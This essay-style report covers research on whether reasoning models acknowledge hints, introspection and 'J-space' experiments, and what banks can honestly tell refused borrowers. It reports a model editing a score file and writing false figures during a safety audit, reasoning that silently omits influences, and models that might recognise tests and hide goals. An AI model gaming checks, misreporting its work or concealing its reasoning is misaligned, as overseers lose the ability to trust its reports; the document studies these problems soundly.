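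In 2025 Chen and colleagues gave six kinds of hint to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that changed its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models and collected 10,276 answers that had changed to match a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also depended on the hint:

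| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend on how they are measured as well as on the model. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice Chen's, while Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured 59%. Young's hints were more explicit than Chen's, which may have made them easier for the model to mention, and the judges used different standards. On Young's data, a second scoring method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons within one study are safer. Chua and Evans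 found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence far more often than a DeepSeek model without reasoning training, which did so 7% of the time.

Users who see only the final answer learn much less about what influenced it. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation may be that the question asked them only to choose an option. Either way, a company that shows customers only the final answer may leave out the most informative part of the output.

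### When the influence is harder to see

In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied the influence of the user's own opinions, which is subtler than that of a planted hint. They gave 15 open-weight models questions such as how to approach a county vote on resettling refugees. The models could learn the user's politics either from the user's message or from a tool that fetched material such as emails. Some versions summarised the user's views, while others left the model to infer them.

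The researchers looked for reasoning text that recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than mentioning the user's views. They calculated

silent matches = share of answers that match the user's view × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

If half the answers match and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers are silent matches. Silent matches were 3 to 21 percentage points more common on every model when the information came through a tool. They were also more common in nearly every comparison when the model had to infer the user's views.

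Some silent matches may be coincidences. Each question had two sides, and only 43–58% of answers took the user's side, so a model that ignored the user could have matched fairly often. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding cases where the model took a firm position without the cue. But if information from tools influences answers less, more of the matches in those cases will be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

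Instructing models to attribute every piece of information to its source didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models and widened it for four. For some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent matches became more common for information in the user's message.

Reasoning text is more dependable when the model needs it to work out the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares hints that state an answer with hints that require a calculation to find it. It extends a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues to eleven models and reports the same result across them, that the reasoning stays informative when using the hint takes written work. This makes sense because a network can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next token, so in a longer calculation the text has to carry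 the intermediate results.

This gives a borrower little protection against simple prejudice, because a model can lower her score for her postcode without writing out any reasoning, even though it may need written steps to calculate her monthly repayments.

### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider?

An explanation given after the answer should at least help someone predict what the model would do if the input changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built an automated system that tests explanations this way in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code that generates random numbers, and gave the range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", which suggest a range, but the arithmetic used them differently. With the original names, the model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. With the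 names changed to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

The researchers then trained models on thousands of such experiments to predict whether a change would alter their own behaviour. The models improved a great deal, including on kinds of prompt that were not in their training data. But they did only about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw just the transcript and the proposed change.

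Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has privileged access, meaning information about its own internal state that an outside observer lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, giving both the same data about the model being predicted. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Earlier experiments by other researchers had mixed results, and both of these models are small, so larger ones may have some privileged access.

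Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the trained model's behaviour, but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

### Asking a model about an injected concept

The strongest evidence that models have some access to their own states comes from experiments in which researchers change a state and ask about it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

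- **Accuracy:** the report is true.
- **Grounding:** the report would change if the internal state changed.
- **Internality:** the model could not have worked out the state by reading its own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation:** the network represents the fact that it is in the state before it reports it.

The story about carrying the 1 is inaccurate. A chatbot's statement that it is a transformer is accurate, but it isn't grounded if the chatbot is only repeating what it learned in training.

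To test for introspection, the researchers recorded a model's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on similar ordinary text. They then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 said it did, and that the thought seemed related to loudness or shouting. It said this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

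With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary commercial models never reported one, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. A positive report is therefore good evidence of an injection in this setting, but a denial, like a passed audit, is only weak evidence against one.

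The experiment meets the first three conditions in the successful trials but gives only indirect evidence for the fourth. The researchers also warn that the models may have invented other details, such as how intense the thought felt.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open-source models. The models could detect that something was unusual even when they could not reliably identify it, and sometimes named the wrong concept. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate detection rates with no false alarms. They report that the ability comes largely from post-training, so it may vary between models with the same pre-training.

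### The part of the activity a model can describe

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers described which internal states a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it calculates the average of

change in the final layer's activations ÷ small change in this layer's activations

over later positions in the text and a thousand prompts. Combining the result with the weights that turn final activations into words gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Activity in that direction makes the model more likely to say the token at some point, though not necessarily next.

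Usually about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. The researchers call the combinations these directions can form the J-space. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations at any layer, so by this measure most of the model's activity lies outside it.

In one test from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split the model's internal representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space, which held about 6–7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then swapped one concept for another using only one part at a time, at equal strength. The new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the part inside the J-space, and in 5% when they swapped the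 part outside it.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the method selects directions that affect what the model says. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a further experiment that shows more clearly what the J-space leaves out. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it. Its report about the language did not depend on the process that kept its writing in Spanish.

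The addition case could have a similar cause, with the two paths running outside the J-space, but this experiment didn't test that. The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, so those are less likely to be specific to Claude.

A model may also omit something it could report. During a safety audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it wrote the false figures, "manipulation" was active in its J-space, which a user who read only its output might not have learned.

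### What a self-explanation is worth as evidence

The hint experiments give a rough idea of how much reassurance reasoning text can provide. Suppose an applicant's postcode influences 20% of a bank's decisions, and the reasoning mentions it in 70% of those cases and in no others. The postcode then influenced about 7% of the decisions whose reasoning doesn't mention it. If the reasoning mentions it only 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did with hints, the figure is about 16%, only slightly below the original 20%. Nobody knows how often the reasoning would mention such an influence in real loan decisions.

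An explanation is more useful if it names a cause, because someone can test it. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, researchers can cut that text short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the answer depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others. When the explanation comes after the answer, researchers can change the supposed cause and run the model again. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that a full investigation costs about $1–2, which is small compared with most loans.

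A language model may refuse a borrower and write that her debts were the reason. The bank can test this by resubmitting her application with only the debts lowered. If the model usually accepts the changed application, the bank has grounds to tell her that her debts made a difference. Without such a test or other independent evidence, the bank can truthfully tell her what the model wrote, but not that this was why the model refused her.

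## What honest disclosure requires, and what opacity takes away

A bank employee tells a borrower, "The model rejected your application because of your debts." If the employee took that reason from an explanation the model generated of its own decision, or picked the most likely reason from a list, they have claimed more than they had grounds for, even if they believe the reason and it is true.

Honest disclosure about a system has three conditions:

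1. The speaker has adequate grounds for everything they assert.
2. They leave out nothing they know whose absence would lead the audience to a false conclusion about something that matters to them.
3. They say what they don't know, wherever the audience would otherwise assume that they know it.

Strictly, the last condition is part of the one before it, since failing to mention what one doesn't know is also an omission. It is listed separately because people who check a statement for omissions tend to look for facts they withheld and forget the questions they couldn't answer.

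### What counts as adequate grounds

Philosophers have argued for about thirty years over what entitles a person to assert something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on assertion sets out four main answers: the claim must be true, or the speaker must believe it, be justified in believing it, or know it.

Justified belief is the best standard for honesty. Suppose someone says "I have a cat at home", unaware that thieves have just taken it. The statement is false, but nobody would call it dishonest. If the same person had said they had no cat, they would have been lying, even though the statement happened to be true. Likewise, an employee who invents a reason for a refusal is lying even if it happens to be the real one. Belief alone isn't enough either, because the employee may believe the debts were the reason only because debts sound like a plausible one.

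It is harder to say how strong the grounds must be. Suppose an audit finds that debt made the difference in 98% of a bank's refusals, and the bank hasn't checked this borrower's case. Telling her "it was your debts" is like telling someone "your lottery ticket didn't win" before anyone has seen the result. A ticket in a big lottery is far more than 98% likely to lose, yet many people feel that the speaker has claimed too much. Some philosophers reject that intuition. The bank can avoid the dispute by checking her case, or by giving her the 98% figure and saying that it hasn't checked.

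According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, several philosophers think the standard for asserting something varies with context, so that some situations require knowledge and others require less. This is plausible, since a hunch may be enough when someone explains why a streaming service recommended a film, but not when they explain why a court kept someone in prison.

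Some speakers don't care whether they have grounds for what they say. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit, which *Lying, deception, and related concepts* describes as indifference to the truth of one's statements. An employee who tells every refused applicant "it was your debts" just to end the phone call doesn't care whether it's true. Opaque models make this easy because most applicants' files contain something that would pass for a reason, and nobody at the company can contradict it.

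### Misleading without lying

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that they believe it. On this definition, nobody can lie simply by staying silent or by saying something they believe to be true. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before.

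Philosophers call misleading someone with a true statement "paltering". Suppose a borrower asks whether the model used her postcode, and the bank replies that the model has no field for postcodes. That is true, but the model does use the average house price in her street. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher counts as deception both misleading truths and deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. Honest disclosure has to rule out both, because a bank could otherwise mislead its customers without lying.

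### What honest disclosure is not

Honest disclosure requires adequate grounds as well as sincerity. A bank employee who trusts a printout of Shapley values may tell a borrower in good faith that paying off her debt will get her the loan, but the printout isn't adequate grounds for that claim. Much of the blame belongs to whoever at the bank chose the printout and should have known its limits.

Honest disclosure doesn't have to be complete. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, observe that people who have spent months on a decision usually explain it in a few sentences, naming the factor that weighed most and briefly defending it. They add that unnecessary detail can make a decision less transparent. A bank may leave out nearly everything about its model, as long as what it discloses doesn't mislead.

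A bank that publishes its model's weights makes no claim about why anyone was refused. Duede's point that weights are open to inspection yet mostly unintelligible applies to the bank's own staff as well. A company could publish every weight and still lie about what its model does, but it would run a greater risk of getting caught because outsiders could run the model and test the company's claims.

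Honest disclosure also doesn't require the audience to understand, just as a lie doesn't have to be believed to be a lie. But a speaker who can see a misunderstanding coming has to deal with it. Suppose software detects 95% of cancers and correctly clears 95% of healthy people, and one person in 100 has the disease. Out of 10,000 people, it will flag 95 of the 100 who are ill and 495 of the 9,900 who aren't, so only about 16% of the people it flags have cancer. A doctor who tells a flagged patient that the software is "95% accurate", knowing she will think she is 95% likely to have cancer, misleads her even though the figure is correct.

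### The argument from opacity

For black boxes, the need for adequate grounds leads to a simple argument:

1. To say how a model reached an output is to assert something about its mechanism, meaning what it computed between the input and the output.
2. An honest assertion needs adequate grounds.
3. For an opaque model, even experts often lack adequate grounds for assertions about its mechanism.
4. So even experts often can't honestly say how an opaque model reached its output.

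The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who wants to resist it has to reject one of them.

Müller argues that people who ask why a system refused them want a justification based on reasons, not just a causal account. The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a similar point in a paper that Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*. Tracing the path through a neural network would be like asking a person why they gave an answer and being told which of their neurons had fired.

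Many explanations can justify a decision without describing how the model reached it. A bank might tell a borrower that 30% of its past customers with her income and debts failed to repay, and that it doesn't lend at that level of risk. That could be a good justification for refusing her, and the bank can support it from its records without examining the model. But the model might have refused her because of her job title, with the bank finding a more respectable reason afterwards. If the bank says "this is why our model refused you", it is making a claim about the model that those records don't support. It can honestly say "this is why we think the refusal was right", as long as it doesn't let her mistake that for an account of how the model reached its score.

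People can speculate without being dishonest, because a speculation asserts less than a statement of belief. If a bank employee tells a borrower, "It may have been your debts, but we haven't checked", the statement needs very little support. "We believe it was your debts" needs more than it seems to, because the borrower will assume that someone at the bank has looked into it. A practical test is to imagine her asking, "How do you know?" The employee doesn't need to be certain, but does need a better answer than "it usually is".

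Experts do not always lack grounds for an explanation, which is why the premise includes the word "often". Amodei's statement that developers don't understand their own creations is true of whole models but too strong for some single answers. Understanding comes in degrees, and partial understanding can support a limited claim. For example, researchers who traced Claude's steps from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" had grounds for a partial account of that answer.

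Zerilli goes further in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, granting that researchers often make explanations easy to understand at the expense of completeness, and even of realism, and arguing that this is broadly the right approach. But incompleteness and lack of realism affect honesty very differently. "Texas was one step" is true even though it leaves a lot out, while an easy story about steps the network never took is false, however useful people find it. Someone can still honestly offer that story as a rough guide to what the model will do next, but not as an account of what it did.

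So the argument is narrower than it first appears. It applies only to accounts of the mechanism, and it applies more strongly the more of the mechanism an account is said to describe.

### What experts can still say

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people overstate how much technical opacity prevents disclosure. Even when nobody can follow an algorithm, its owner can usually report the characteristics of the training data, the main design choices, the error rates, and how errors and decisions are distributed across groups. A bank with an opaque model might write to a borrower:

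> We used a neural network to estimate how likely you are to repay. We trained it on loans we made between 2016 and 2024. When we tested it on newer loans, 4% of the borrowers it would have accepted failed to repay. It has made more mistakes about people with short credit histories. We can't say how many of the people it refuses would have repaid, because we didn't lend to them. We don't know how it arrived at your score.

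This disclosure states the purpose, the data, the method, a measured error rate, a known weakness and two unknowns. Only the last sentence is about opacity. The sentence before it would also be true of a simple scorecard, since a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

That gap in the records matters for Cofone and Strandburg's argument. They treat lopsided errors as a warning that an organisation may be serving itself at the public's expense, and propose that such errors create a presumption in favour of further disclosure. A bank loses its own money when it wrongly accepts someone, but a wrong refusal mostly harms the applicant. A self-interested bank would therefore probably make too many wrong refusals, which are the errors it can't count. To estimate them, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people its model would refuse.

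Saying "we don't know" can also be an evasion, even when it is true. Müller draws on criminal law, which judges people by what they should have known as well as what they knew. If the bank could find out in a second whether a smaller debt would have changed the decision, it has little excuse for not knowing.

### When the truth is not enough to act on

Even if every sentence in the bank's letter is honest, the borrower may still be unable to do what she wanted an explanation for.

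The applicant may want to contest the bank's decision. Zerilli and colleagues note that nobody can appeal a decision without knowing its basis. She could check her file for errors, but she wouldn't know which ones had affected the decision. She may also want to plan, but she can't tell from the letter whether to pay off her debts or wait for her credit history to grow. Running the model a few more times with her details changed would help her plan, at least until the bank retrains it. It would help less with an appeal, because she may want to argue that the model's reason was bad, and nobody knows what the reason was.

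Müller, whose main concern is personal data, argues that a person can't give informed consent without knowing at least the main implications of what they are agreeing to. If nobody can foresee what later methods will extract from a patient's records, then even an honest hospital can't tell the patient what she is agreeing to.

But people can often know the main implications of something without knowing how it works. A patient can consent to a painkiller if she knows how often it works, how often it causes harm and what the alternatives are. She can consent to software reading her scan if she knows the same things about it. Müller's argument applies when the implications are unknown, as with future uses of her records.

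People can consent to the unknown up to a point, as volunteers do when they join the first trial of a new drug. The volunteer knows that the risk is unknown, accepts it for a reason, and can walk away. A borrower whose local banks all use opaque models has little ability to walk away. Even if a bank honestly warns her that "we don't know what this model takes into account," she has to accept the model anyway.

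### Is reliability all that matters?

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure how lithium steadies moods. Plausible explanations, meanwhile, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because of a theory of how cancer spreads, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Some writers conclude that medical tools should be judged by whether they work, and that giving up accuracy for a readable model could lead to deaths. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* reports that critics have called the preference for interpretability a "lethal prejudice". It replies that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build them. This reply is strongest if doctors would ignore or misuse the black box. Otherwise, patients might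 reasonably want the more accurate system whatever their doctors prefer.

The theory behind this attitude is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. The philosopher Alvin Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if it was a lucky cup from a bad one.

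Durán and Formanek adapt the theory to computer simulations whose steps nobody can check. Under their computational reliabilism, researchers may believe a simulation's results if it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for this:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
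- robustness analysis, which means checking whether quite different models give the same result;
- the record of past successes and failures with similar methods;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own.

Ordinary reliabilism counts a belief as justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer has no idea whether the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek also require a researcher who relies on a verification method to be able to give reasons for thinking it works, though they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends. Honest disclosure needs their stricter version, because a bank can't honestly tell a customer that its model is reliable if it knows only that the model might be.

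None of this conflicts with the argument from opacity. Reliability gives the bank grounds to believe the model's output, such as that this borrower is a poor risk, but no grounds for saying how the model reached it. In a robustness analysis, if five equally accurate models all rate her a poor risk, the bank has better evidence that she is one. But the five may rely on different features, so their agreement doesn't reveal why any one of them rated her that way.

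Sometimes people don't need the model's reason because they have found a better one. Duede describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of a knot from a set of others. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, which suggested that the properties were connected. The mathematicians worked out which inputs mattered most, formed a conjecture and proved a refined version of it. They can honestly explain why the theorem is true, even if nobody can explain the network, because the proof doesn't depend on the network. Similarly, if an opaque model flags a loan application for fraud and an investigator then finds a forged payslip, the bank can truthfully say that it refused the loan because of the forgery.

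### Conditions nobody tested

The best reply to reliabilism is that a system is reliable only under certain conditions, and people who don't know how it works may not know what those conditions are. Researchers found, for example, that models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care improved their survival. If a hospital had used such a model to decide who could go home, it would have sent home some of the patients in greatest danger, and tests on the old records would not have revealed the problem.

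A reliabilist can rightly answer that the hospital's mistake would have been to use a model for a decision nobody had tested it on, and that a careful trial would have caught the problem. But someone who could read the model would have noticed the strange rule about asthma before any patient was at risk. Grote similarly argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it stops people from making sure that a model will work beyond the cases it was trained on, or from making good decisions with its help.

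Doboszewski and Elder see little need for interpretability where independent checks exist. They sensibly suggest that astronomers who image black holes could use opaque machine learning to get through a growing backlog of data, but should trust it only where other methods provide such checks. A hospital can check software against biopsies. A bank can check it against the repayments of people it accepted, but has almost no evidence about those it refused.

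Krishnan raises a different doubt about interpretability, that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as fairness, which they might achieve more directly. To find out whether a model wrongly refuses more women than men, for instance, it would be better to count its errors, where that is possible, than to study its neurons. But a count covers only the groups somebody thought to compare. If a model treats people badly because they recently changed their surname, a comparison of men and women may show a small gap without revealing the cause.

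### Do people explain themselves any better?

Zerilli and colleagues think that critics hold algorithms to a standard no human could meet. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards. A loan officer may decide within seconds because an applicant is well dressed, then cite the applicant's finances as the reason. Yet we accept a few sentences from judges and loan officers about their beliefs and aims, without asking how their brains reached the decision. Zerilli and colleagues argue that we should want the same kind of explanation from software, and that rules requiring disclosure of its inner workings may be too strict.

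They are right that neither borrowers nor judges need to know how the network works internally, but their argument doesn't make unfounded explanations honest. If the loan officer says "it was your finances" without good reason to think so, that disclosure fails by the same standard as the bank's statement about its model. People often fall short of this standard.

The bank's model is also much easier to test than a loan officer. The bank can run almost the same application through the model a thousand times, changing one irrelevant detail each time, whereas a loan officer would remember the applicant's earlier visits. It is therefore fair to expect more careful statements about the model.

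Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that AI may be as transparent as people are, but denies that this settles whether AI should be held to a higher standard. He argues that human opacity is stable, uniform and safe in ways that AI's is not. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so we have a fair idea of what people are thinking when they give a bad excuse. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and may develop new forms of discrimination and new ways to hide them.

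Calling human beings "safe" is generous. Their uniformity is the stronger point, because it affects how much we can learn from a test. A medical student who correctly diagnoses fifty X-rays is very unlikely to have done it by reading the label that shows which machine took them, but a network may have. When we test a person, we infer a great deal from what we know about other people, and we have much less to draw on when we test a network.

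### Three statements

A company can honestly say "This drug works, but we do not know how" if good trials support it. The claim that the drug works is about what happens to patients who take it, and the right way to test that is to compare them with patients who don't. The company has already admitted that it doesn't know how the drug works, but it also has to say which patients it tested, at what doses and with what side effects.

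Similar claims about software need more care. The drug's molecule will be the same next year, but the software may change, so each new version needs its own evidence. A good score on stored scans shows that the software can spot tumours in those images, but it doesn't show, as a trial could, that patients live longer when doctors use it.

If a bank uses a neural network to decide on loans and tells an applicant, "You were refused because of your debt," it could mean that her debt was a good reason to refuse her, that she would have got the loan with less debt, or that her debt led to the refusal through some process inside the network. The bank can support the first claim with its lending records and the second by running the model again with a lower debt figure, so only the third requires knowledge of the network's mechanism.

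Suppose a bank tells a rejected borrower that the model would have accepted her with £5,000 less debt. She will probably conclude that debt was the only obstacle. If a longer credit history would also have been enough, the statement misleads her, even though it's true. An honest version would be: "With £5,000 less debt and nothing else changed, the model would have accepted you. Two more years of credit history would also have been enough." The bank can say all of this without knowing how the network works internally. It can't say "the model judged that you couldn't afford the repayments", because the network may have learned to treat her level of debt as a sign of something else, such as her age.

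**"Our model does not pursue hidden goals."** This claim is much harder to support than the other two because it concerns what happens inside the model and covers every situation the model might encounter. The developer is also vouching for the absence of goals that, being hidden, it would not have seen.

Tests are weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, because a model might recognise a test and behave well because of it, which a drug can't do. If 3,000 representative trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. But a model that had a hidden goal and recognised the test might pass all 3,000 trials, and so might a model with no such goal. The results would then be poor evidence of how often the model misbehaves when it believes nobody is checking.

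Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that safety requires understanding how a trained system works as a whole, which explaining it piece by piece doesn't provide. That seems right for this claim, because a developer who had traced a hundred answers would still not know what the model was doing in the others. Anyone can see that the network with nine parameters is too small to contain a goal, but nobody can currently say without qualification that a large language model has no goal. A developer can honestly report only what it searched for and how well its search methods work.

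### Which claims need the mechanism

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| "It misses 4% of tumours in scans like the ones we tested" | Tests |
| "It makes as many mistakes about men as about women" | Tests on both groups |
| "A smaller loan would have been approved" | One more run of the same model |
| "It will work as well with a new type of scanner" | Tests with that scanner, or knowledge of what the model relies on |
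| "It recognised the tumour by its ragged edge" | Knowledge of the mechanism |
| "It will never deceive a user" | Knowledge of the mechanism, and of the whole model |

Tests are enough to support claims about what a system does under similar conditions. Claims about how it produced an answer need evidence from inside the system, as do claims about all possible conditions, unless someone can test every one. The new scanner falls between these cases. If a hospital knew that its software responded only to the shape of the tissue, it could reasonably expect the software to work with new equipment. Without that knowledge, it has to retest the software each time it buys a scanner. If a patient asks before then whether the software still works, the honest answer is that nobody has checked.

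## Disclosure in practice: credit refusals, medical consent and AI safety reports

An American lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her credit, it must give her its specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Doctors who use AI to read scans face fewer rules about what to tell patients, and AI companies largely decide what to include in their safety reports.

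### What an American lender must tell a refused applicant

Lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. According to Shanklin and colleagues, this requirement is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants correct errors or improve their chances. False reasons serve neither purpose. A lender that refused someone because of her race could hide this by giving an innocuous reason.

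Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice, requires the lender to give its principal reasons and to be specific. Under the text quoted on BankersOnline, a lender can't simply tell an applicant that she fell short of a qualifying score or of its internal standards. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, is the federal agency responsible for the regulation. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* sets out the official interpretation, which includes these rules:

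- The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender must name the real factor even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The example is the age of a car.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".
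- There is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- If the application passes an automated score and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed.

So the lender has to know which factors mattered most to the applicant's score, but it doesn't have to describe how the model combined them. That duty is much easier to meet with a black box, because the lender can learn a good deal about which factors mattered by changing them and rerunning the model. But it also makes the notice less useful to the applicant. If the notice gives "length of residence" as the reason, she knows which entry in her file to check, but not whether to wait one year or five before applying again.

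### How lenders turn a score into reasons

With an old-fashioned scorecard, each factor earns the applicant some points, and the lender can see where she lost them. The CFPB's commentary accepts two ways of choosing the reasons. One compares her points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other compares them with the average among all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 60:

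| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 | 24 | 38 |
| Credit history | 15 | 26 | 24 |
| Time at address | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 45 | 62 | 76 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 11 points behind on credit history and 4 behind on debts. Compared with all applicants, she is 9 points behind on credit history and 18 behind on debts. The leading reason depends on which method the lender picks, and the regulation allows both. The first method seems more useful to her because it compares her with people who narrowly got the loan. A lender that names both factors avoids most of the problem.

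A neural network or a set of several hundred decision trees has no points to compare, so lenders often use Shapley values, which divide the difference between her score and a reference score among the factors. On a simple scorecard, the Shapley values measured against the average applicant equal the gaps in the last column with the sign reversed. They are a natural extension of the second accepted method, but once the factors interact, she can no longer use them to predict what would happen if she changed one factor.

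*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes a version closer to the first method. It compares the refused applicant with applicants who passed and swaps in her details one block at a time, such as everything about her credit cards. The block with the largest share of the difference becomes the leading candidate for a reason. The shares add up exactly, but the paper warns that this doesn't show that the lender chose suitable applicants for the comparison. The lender also can't tell from a block's share which detail to name. The credit-card block might stand out because she owes a lot or because her limit is low, and she would need to do different things about each.

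Even the way a lender groups features can change the explanation. Suppose a model refuses people only if they have a high card balance, a low card limit and a short credit history, and the lender compares a refused applicant with someone who has none of these. If the lender treats the three features separately, each gets a Shapley value of one third, so the card features together account for two thirds of the refusal and are the main reason for it. If the lender treats the card features as one block, that block and credit history each get one half, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

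*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes that lenders widely use SHAP and LIME to explain credit models, but the results are not legally sufficient on their own. A lender can get better evidence by replacing a refused applicant's card balance with that of someone who was approved, then doing the same with the card limit, then with both together, and measuring how far the score moves each time.

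Language models can fail more crudely, by giving reasons based on information they never received. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested several of them on real mortgage applications, changing the neighbourhood so that each application appeared once in a mostly White area and once in a minority area. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history in 52.6% of the versions set in Black areas of Georgia and 45.9% of those set in White areas, although the applications contained no credit information. An applicant who received this reason would search her credit report for a problem the model had no evidence of. A lender could catch the mistake without interpretability tools by comparing the reasons with the data it had supplied.

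### The 2022 circular on complex algorithms

In May 2022 the CFPB wrote in Circular 2022-03 that lenders must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal, even if they use models whose reasons they can't accurately identify (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*). The ABA Banking Journal (2022) quotes the bureau's statement that a lender can't excuse itself because its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand". In practice, this meant that a lender who couldn't find a model's reasons shouldn't use it to refuse people.

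That rule can have a drawback. FinRegLab points out that more accurate models can approve more qualified borrowers, but the complexity that makes them accurate can also make them harder to explain. It adds that not all machine-learning models used in lending are less transparent than older models.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same notices (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It announced the withdrawal in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center counts 67 withdrawn documents and advises lawyers on how they can still use them in court (NCLC, 2025).

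The withdrawal removed the bureau's explanation of the duty, but the duty still applies because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. For example, the 2023 circular covered the sample forms on which lenders tick common reasons for a refusal, but under an appendix to the regulation, ticking the closest reason still isn't enough if the lender used a different factor.

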